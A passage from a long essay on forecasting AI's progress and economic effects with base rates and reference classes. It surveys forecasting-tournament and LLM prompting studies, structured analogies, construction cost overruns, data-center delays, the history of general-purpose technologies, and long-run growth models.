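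The gap is large, but forecasters weren't randomly assigned to tick the box. The researchers adjusted scores for question difficulty, which doesn't remove differences between those who ticked it and those who didn't. Careful forecasters may look up base rates and also do many other things well. Such correlations can mislead. For example, forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" had a very poor average score of 1.04, probably because people conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. Chang and colleagues also thought it would go too far to conclude that the other principles had no effect.

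Researchers have also used software to analyze what forecasters wrote, and found that the most accurate forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often and did more to weigh conflicting considerations. This is consistent with a benefit from base rates, but it has the same weakness as the tick boxes. The clean test would be to teach one group only about reference classes and compare it with a group taught everything else.

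### Telling language models to use base rates

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding a single instruction to a language model's prompt while keeping everything else the same. Four models from 2024 each answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended. The study compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability.

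The "Base Rate First" prompt told the model to give the historical frequency of similar events and adjust from there. The table shows how this and four related prompts changed the Brier score, which here runs from 0 to 1, half the tournament's scale. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. Negative changes mean better forecasts, and an asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

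| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Analogical reasoning | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

In the main analysis, Base Rate First improved the score by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The simpler test overstates how certain the results are because it treats about 390 forecasts as independent, although they come from four models answering the same 100 questions. The two best prompts each lowered the average forecast from 45% to 43%. If most of the events didn't happen, some of the prompts' benefit could come from these slightly lower forecasts.

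Asking for several reference classes helped less than asking for one base rate, though the difference is too small to mean much. The prompt for Bayesian reasoning clearly made forecasts worse. Its forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, and the extra confidence wasn't justified.

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested prompts together and added two models trained to reason at length before answering. Pairing Base Rate First with frequency-based reasoning changed the score by −0.004, and no combination produced a reliable improvement. It's hard to know what this means for people, because a model may already use base rates without being told to, and these models had to recall a frequency rather than look it up.

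The forecasting agents of 2026 can look up information. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a dated news archive and a tool for running code, whose intended uses include estimating base rates. All 12 models they tested scored better with access to the research tools. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with similar tools and lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions with two or more possible answers. These comparisons varied the tools, the agents' memory and the training method, but they didn't test whether starting from a base rate helps.

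### Structured analogies

A forecaster who can't find enough cases for a base rate may still know two or three similar ones. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect that people usually stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. They cite US officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing it with Milford Haven in Britain, a port that hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

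Their procedure is meant to prevent this:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches what happened in it.
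5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast with a fixed rule, such as choosing the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

One expert, for example, had to predict how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. The expert listed three analogies and rated how similar each was to the bid: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had the highest rating and matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the offered price, so that was the forecast.

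Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by athletes and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and threw out answers from experts who recognized them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
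| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| – with one analogy | 38% |
| – with two or more | 56% |
| – with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were correct. Applying the fixed rule to the same experts' analogies gave correct forecasts 45% of the time. Neither long experience nor discussing the problem with other people made forecasts more accurate.

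Green and Armstrong also tried counting all the analogies and choosing the outcome that most of them supported. This was correct only 40% of the time, and following each expert's closest analogy worked better. That suggests two analogies are not better than one because they are a small step toward a base rate. The reason may be that people who can think of several similar cases know more about that kind of conflict.

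The design has other weaknesses. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods at random, and they requested more answers for whichever method had too few. They also moved experts who couldn't think of an analogy into the group using unaided judgment. Those experts were right 34% of the time, and counting them as users of structured analogies would lower that method's accuracy from 46% to roughly 42%. The main comparison rests on eight conflicts, and its p-value of 0.04 comes from a test for a difference in only one direction.

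*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later tested a simpler version on two government programs: a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. Experts forecast quantities such as the percentage of eligible students who would buy a laptop. The 20 experts who used analogies were 8.4% more accurate than the 20 who used unaided judgment. In this version the experts made the final forecast themselves, a step at which Green and Armstrong's experts had lost accuracy. The experts recalled only about one analogy each on average.

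Group methods seemed to do much better. Ten experts who revised their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback from each other improved on unaided judgment by 27%, and five who discussed the questions in person improved by 54%. But a single group of five is very little evidence, and its members had also listed and rated analogies. The ten experts had been more accurate than the unaided group on four of the five questions before they received any feedback, so they may just have been better forecasters.

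### An AI example

Green and Armstrong's method suits questions about what people will decide. Suppose the leading AI companies agree not to train larger models for a year, and a forecaster wants to know whether the agreement will last. The possible outcomes are that every company complies for the full year, that at least one breaks the agreement, or that formal rules replace it. An expert might fill in the form like this, with made-up ratings:

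| Case | Similarity | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' pause on some genetic engineering experiments, 1974–75 | 6 | Formal rules replace it |
| Pause in nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1958–61 | 5 | Everyone complies for a year |
| Oil producers' agreements to limit output | 4 | At least one member breaks it |

The rule selects the biologists, so the forecast is that formal rules will replace the agreement. An expert who thought commercial rivalry mattered most might rate the oil producers 7, and the forecast would then be that someone breaks the agreement.

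The expert also uses judgment when matching cases to outcomes. The nuclear pause lasted nearly three years before the Soviet Union resumed testing. It counts as a success if the question is about one year, but someone who cares whether such agreements last would call it a failure. If the expert codes it as a failure, two of the three cases are failures, and counting cases would give a different forecast from following the closest case. The form shows all these choices, so others can challenge them. It doesn't give a probability, and going by Green and Armstrong's results, forecasts made this way are wrong about half the time.

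### The case against analogies for AI risk

Analogies in arguments about AI risk are usually much less structured than this. Writers compare advanced AI to humans arriving among other apes, to an alien species, to a child who grows up with its parents' values, or to a corporation. Each comparison suggests a different outcome, so arguments based on them easily turn into reference class tennis.

Some people who work on AI risk think these comparisons do more harm than good. They object that people often use an analogy in place of an argument. For example, someone might compare AI to a new species because it will compete with people for resources. That claim needs its own evidence, and once there is evidence, the comparison adds little. A comparison based only on the fact that both are intelligent leaves out differences that could matter more, such as people's ability to test AI systems before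 using them.

A partial defense is that it's hard to forecast anything without comparing it to something. On this view, a reference class is a more systematic kind of analogy, and forecasters should weigh many comparisons openly, as Freitas-Groff did for AI catastrophe. That makes cherry-picking harder but doesn't rule it out.

Analogies are easier to defend as a way to identify possibilities than as a way to estimate how likely they are. The fate of other apes shows that a more capable species can end up controlling a less capable one without setting out to do so. Green and Armstrong's results don't support stronger claims, because their experts compared strikes with other strikes and takeovers with other takeovers, and knew how the earlier ones had ended.

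### From 102 days to 2100

Tournament questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Most were about events with many precedents, such as leaders losing office and countries testing missiles. The experiments are therefore relevant to many short-term questions about AI, such as whether a company will release a model by March or whether a regulator will open an investigation.

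The experiments provide much less guidance on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters answered that question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but nobody can score their answers for decades. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether base rates help people tell one small probability from another. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.01% gets almost exactly zero. That difference is about 150 times smaller than a typical gain from an hour of training, even though the first forecast is a hundred times higher than the second.

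## Evidence from construction and software projects

Students, builders and programmers regularly predict how long their projects will take and how much they will cost, and they learn the results within a few years. Their records are some of the best evidence that base rates can correct a bias.

### Students and their deadlines

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the “Planning Fallacy”*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honors theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average but took 56. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

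Students who predicted they would take longer tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, but most finished later than they had predicted. When other students thought aloud while making a prediction, 74% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and only 7% were about earlier projects.

Planning in more detail can make the bias worse. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a study in which people expected to finish their Christmas shopping four days before Christmas. Another group, asked first to describe exactly where and when they would shop, expected to finish more than a week before. Both groups finished three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished.

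The obvious remedy is to ask people about the past before they predict. Buehler and colleagues tried this with 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. Others did the same, then worked out what date that pattern implied for the tutorial and described how they might finish on that date.

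| | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions about the past | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made no significant difference on its own. Applying it to the tutorial removed the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate, because overestimates replaced some of the underestimates.

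A forecast based only on past experience would have been less accurate. These students said they usually finished such assignments about a day before the deadline, but finished this one almost four days before. In a small example of the reference class problem, the hour-long tutorial may have had little in common with the coursework they were remembering.

### Setting a budget from past overruns

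Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, turned the outside view into a budgeting procedure known as reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes its first use, on British transport projects:

1. Choose a class of completed projects, large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one. For roads, he used 172 projects.
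2. For each project, compare the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. Sort the overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable, and find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded. Add this percentage, called the uplift, to the new estimate.

In the road data, 80% of projects had an overrun of 32% or less. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of going over budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million.

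| Accepted risk of going over budget | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A government with many projects can accept a 50% risk of going over budget, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others, but a city building a single railway will usually want more certainty.

In 2004 the engineering firm Arup used these figures to review the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The rail uplifts gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget (255 × 1.40) and £400 million for an 80% chance (255 × 1.57). By this standard, the project was more likely than not to exceed the promoters' total. Arup thought its own figures were probably low too, because the uplifts were meant for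 projects at the point of approval and this one was at an earlier stage. The tram line that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned lines in a shortened route and cost about £776 million. The two projects aren't strictly comparable, but £400 million looks too low.

Average overruns vary widely by type of project. The figures for roads, bridges and rail come from Flyvbjerg, and the others come from *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues.

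| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Roads | 20% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% |
| Rail | 45% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Dams | 96% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |

The average cost overrun for IT projects is misleading. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found that these overruns follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which a few projects account for much of the total. Suppose 90 of 100 software projects finish on budget and the other ten cost eight times their budgets. The average overrun is 70%, but adding 70% to every budget would be unnecessary for the 90 projects and far too little for the other ten. The British guidance that Flyvbjerg describes had no probability distribution for IT projects, only a range of uplifts from 10% to 200%.

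### What happened in Britain

A review for the British Treasury found that 50 large public projects cost an average of 38% more than estimated. In 2003 the Treasury told departments to correct for optimism using data from past projects, and in 2004 the transport department published Flyvbjerg's uplifts. Denmark soon made the method mandatory too, and several other governments have used it on individual projects. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, but it hasn't become common in the United States.

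Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5%. Each project was meant to have a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did. American planners, who simulated each project's risks instead, aimed for 70%, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

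Park's comparison of 5% with the earlier 38% makes the method look better than it was. The 38% came from public projects in general, but 35 of the 39 later projects were in the road category, and roads had overrun by only about 20% before the reform. A road that costs 20.4% more than its original estimate costs only 4.7% more than a budget set 15% above that estimate (1.204/1.15 = 1.047), and 4.7% was also the average overrun for Park's 35 road projects. So the larger budgets could account for the whole improvement, even if planners had not become any better at estimating costs.

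That is still a success, since the method is meant to produce budgets that are right on average. But the British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so correcting the bias left large errors in individual forecasts, as it did with the students. Park also had to leave out canceled projects, which may have been among the worst.

Most other evaluations test the method on projects that have already finished. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found the results generally positive, with exceptions. In data on 420 Turkish public buildings, past overruns improved early cost estimates, but other statistical methods did better once there was a detailed design. Iceland's road authority had little to gain because its forecasts were already good. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones,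 with no overall economic gain.

### Objections to the method

Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors can't explain most cost overruns, because such errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as methods improved. Instead, costs were consistently underestimated over 70 years, and the errors did not shrink. He blames a mixture of optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters competing for money. Critics such as Peter Love reply that projects are complex and uncertain, and that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

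The adjustment works the same way whatever causes the underestimates, as long as the cause stays the same. But promoters who know the government will add 40% to their estimate can submit a lower one. Flyvbjerg expected the method to achieve little where promoters deliberately submit low estimates, unless independent reviewers check the forecasts and promoters are penalized for bad ones. Kahneman told Park that it should work in those cases too, if an independent agency checks the forecasts. The British results fit Kahneman's view, though they come from only 39 projects.

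Overruns can also come from how funders select projects. If funders prefer cheap proposals, they will tend to pick ones with underestimated costs, so approved projects will overrun on average even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. An uplift based on approved projects corrects for this when the next project has gone through the same selection, but it would be too high for a proposal chosen at random. Leaving canceled projects out of the data can make the uplift too low.

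Larger budgets may also encourage waste. Flyvbjerg quotes a construction industry saying that reserves "will be spent simply because they are there", and recommends tight contracts and incentives to control costs. The median project in Park's British data finished about 5% under budget, so builders didn't always spend the whole reserve, though they might have spent even less with a smaller one.

### Data centers

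This method is much easier to apply to data centers than to AGI, because companies have built many data centers, they announce dates, and satellites can photograph the progress.

Sightline Climate (2026), a data company, found that 26% of the data center capacity due in 2025 ran late and that another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. About 16 gigawatts were due in 2026 across roughly 140 projects, a quarter of which hadn't disclosed how they would get their electricity. Sightline cited the 2025 record in predicting more delays. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), it forecast that 30% to 50% of large data centers would be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition.

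Sightline's other figures suggest an even worse result. Early in 2026, only 5 of the 16 gigawatts due that year were under construction, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. If the other 11 gigawatts really hadn't been started, about two thirds of the year's capacity should have missed its date.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline counted the wrong projects. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center construction. They say that two large cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, and that many of the supposedly late projects were press announcements with no financing, equipment orders or grid connection. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the big cloud companies'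 own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones.

So the base rate depends heavily on whether the reference class is announced projects or those with equipment on order and construction under way. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites data showing that 90% of the 583 projects developers announced in 2025 hadn't reached the construction stage. A forecaster can improve on the overall base rate by checking how far a project has got.

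Projects under construction run late too. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven, partly because suppliers were late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than planned. They still consider that fast for the industry.

Getting power to a site can cause longer delays than constructing the building. An Oracle campus in New Mexico was supposed to start operating in late 2026, but it needs a new gas pipeline. The state refused access to its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June 2026 Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power until 2029.

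These sources give the share of capacity that ran late and some individual delays, but a planner needs the whole distribution of delays to calculate a schedule uplift. The reference class is also changing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the largest new project is always bigger than almost everything in its class. Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

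### Why this doesn't work for AGI

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the computing power behind new models will grow more slowly as companies come to depend on larger data centers and new chip factories, which take longer to build. Forecasters can use records of past construction projects to help estimate these construction times as one part of an AI forecast.

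Overrun data from construction and software projects can't provide a date for AGI, because an uplift corrects an existing plan by adding the typical overrun to its estimate. Arup could calculate one for a tram because it had an estimate of £255 million and a record of how much other rail projects had overrun. AGI has no such record, and no AI company has a design for it that engineers know will work once they build it.

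Adding the usual delay for software to a predicted date for AGI is hard to justify, because there is no reason to expect a prediction about a whole field to be wrong in the same direction as a promoter's schedule for a project. The median date in the latest large survey of AI researchers, for example, was earlier than in the one before, whereas construction schedules usually slip later. Software is also a poor source of uplifts because a few extreme cases have so much effect on the average.

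Flyvbjerg thought his method worked best for projects that are new to the people building them but use well-known technology. That description fits a company's first data center but not AGI. He acknowledged that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

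## Economic history: general-purpose technologies and growth revolutions

Forecasters of AI's effect on the whole economy usually turn to economic history, and they have drawn two very different lessons from it. Some treat AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power, electricity or computing, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Those technologies took decades after their invention to raise yearly growth, and then raised it by perhaps a percentage point. Others compare AI to the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which made the economy grow many times faster than before.

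### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. At its peak, between 1850 and 1870, it added about 0.4.

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5% a year for a decade, and the economic historian Paul David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in growth to the motors.

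Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see them everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to about 3% in the mid-1990s, then fell back after a decade.

Electric motors took so long to raise productivity because factories were built around steam power. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners put up buildings of several stories to keep the machines close to the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. At first, most owners just replaced the engine with one large electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came from giving every machine its own small motor, which let owners use lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order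 of the work. But this usually meant building a new factory, and the old ones still had years of use left. It also took time to train engineers and managers to design the new kind.

The wait for a large effect was about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt, 40 for electricity, counting from Edison, and 25 for computing, counting from the first commercial microprocessor (1971). This shortening depends on the starting date chosen for computing. Counting from the first electronic computers in the 1940s makes the last wait 50 years, so the trend is weak evidence that the next wait will be shorter still. The three cases also can't show how often promising technologies fail to have such effects, because people call a technology "general-purpose" only after it has spread.

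### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no useful reference class for human extinction by AI, but they do use one for AI's economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

Their argument starts from the claim that a technology helps or harms people when they use it, not when someone develops it. They divide the path from development to use into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan split diffusion in two and listed what slows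 each stage:

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products must be reliable, and a model can be capable without being reliable | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time; safety | Surveys |
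| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations, laws and norms must change | Economic indicators |

On this argument, better models don't remove most of these limits, because the limits lie outside the models. A hospital can't rely on a tool just because it did well in testing. Epic, a health software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety concerns limited how fast companies could expand the trials. Earlier general-purpose technologies also took decades to spread, because organizations had to change to use them.

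The argument combines a reference class with a causal explanation of why its members were slow. This makes it stronger than a list of three cases, but the explanation has to hold for AI too.

### Does AI spread differently?

One objection is that AI can skip the slow parts of adoption. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, argues that AI is general enough to use like an assistant, with no new equipment and often without an employer's permission. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

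In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to a tool and changing how you work. In an American Medical Association survey, 76% of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They concede that instant access removes one source of delay, which they think has made diffusion slightly faster. Measured adoption therefore depends heavily on which uses the survey question covers. Neither figure measures whether patients are better off or whether hospitals can treat more of them.

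A harder objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. AI companies face few regulations and know their own tools well, so they can use AI to speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to lead to systems that can remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. It also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars may only show that AI needed far more data than people do.

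Even if a self-driving car learns quickly, companies still have to prove that it is safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes a huge number of miles to show that a car has fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design, and that the tasks it speeds up are often not the ones causing the delay. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

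*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, are a better reference class for AI than electricity or the personal computer. It also argues that slow institutions are evidence about institutions, not about what the technology will eventually do. Both points seem right, but the first supports fast adoption more than a large economic effect, since American productivity growth was weak while smartphones spread.

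### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week or two set off his dispute with Yudkowsky over method. The forecast comes from a paper he had written a decade earlier, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), in which he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He assumed that history consists of a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate.

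His 2000 revision has two models. The simpler one adds the modes together, as if the old and new economies grew side by side. It gives the best-known doubling times but needs an extra mode that he found hard to interpret. In his preferred model, each mode blends gradually into the next. Both models begin with the growth of animal brains, which isn't economic growth.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Speed-up over previous mode, preferred model |
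|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 246 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 144 times |

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones, which were factors of 246 and 144. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by these factors gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

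The simple sum gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from about three weeks to four years. This is because it splits the move from farming to industry into two steps, which makes its last two speed-ups only 15 and 4 times. Hanson called the forecast from his preferred model "remarkably precise", but much of that precision comes from treating the Industrial Revolution as one jump.

He estimated the date of the next jump from how much the economy grew during each mode. Growth during the hunting and farming modes implied that the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. He also checked the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival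 of industry about 40 years later than when it was fitted to the complete data.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* presents growth modes as an alternative to a smoother picture, in which growth has sped up more or less continuously as the economy became larger. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a statistical model of the smoother picture. Leaving out random shocks and a small correction, its core is

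growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B,

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46.

Each doubling of world output therefore takes 68% as long as the one before. In a blog post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman noted that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this rule, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6, and so on. These times add up to about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, gives a median date of 2047.

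Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks growth could speed up enormously, perhaps because of AI, or the economy could collapse. He calls this an outside view, but he extrapolates a trend, whereas Hanson uses a reference class, though a very small one.

The data are a serious weakness for both. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so the economic historian Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated it from population figures and an assumed link between population growth and income. The population figures are themselves rough guesses. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument.

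The model's fit to the data supports his caution, because most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, and only about a fifth should if the model is right. The historical data are smoother than the model predicts, possibly because the people who estimated the ancient figures smoothed them. The model also implies a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that growth never explodes, but this is calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

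A similar extrapolation has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) tried to explain both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration with one theory. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year.

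For most of history, he argues, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a larger population raised output per person as well as total output. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop. Ideas also became harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if each new idea takes more effort than the last, just keeping growth steady requires a growing number of researchers. On this theory, it is unsurprising that growth stopped accelerating.

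AI could restore the loop if it could replace people in both production and research. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This is a causal argument, and history supports it only by showing that a similar loop may once have worked. The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human labor. If AI instantly did nine hours of a ten-hour job, a worker could do at most ten times as many jobs. A tenfold rise over 30 years is growth of 8% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would reach that limit in about nine years, and growth would stall until AI could do the last hour too.

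The long-run acceleration in growth is also less impressive than it looks on a chart. According to Davidson, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extrapolating from there to 30% relies on two tenfold increases, and the data for the first are very poor. Davidson gave more weight to the steady trend for the near future and to the acceleration for longer periods, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. In the expert survey he reviewed, every respondent was at least 90% confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI.

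The table compares these precedents, along with the smartphone comparison and the steady trend.

| Class | Cases in it | Implied speed and size of change | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computing | Decades; roughly 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points of extra yearly growth at the peak | AI will have to wait for slow organizations, as earlier technologies did |
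| Consumer digital technologies | Smartphones, search, social media | Wide use within years; little measured effect on productivity | Wide use of AI will change work as little as these did |
| Growth modes | Hunting, farming, industry, and sometimes animal brains | A jump within about a century; output doubles every few weeks to every few years | Three or four jumps are enough to predict another |
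| Long-run acceleration (a trend) | One series of world output since 10,000 BCE | Growth above 30% a year by the 2040s | The trend survived the slowdown in population growth |
| Steady growth (a trend) | The richest economies since about 1870 | About 2% a year per person | AI won't replace the people whose numbers limit growth |

### What the 2025 and 2026 data show

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The figure jumped when the bureau broadened the question from producing goods or services to any business function. Under the new wording, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it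 rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next figures may not be comparable, because an executive order has made the bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead.

Businesses expected roughly this. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts use much higher, with more than half of businesses paying for AI by September, but its spending data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers aren't a random sample.

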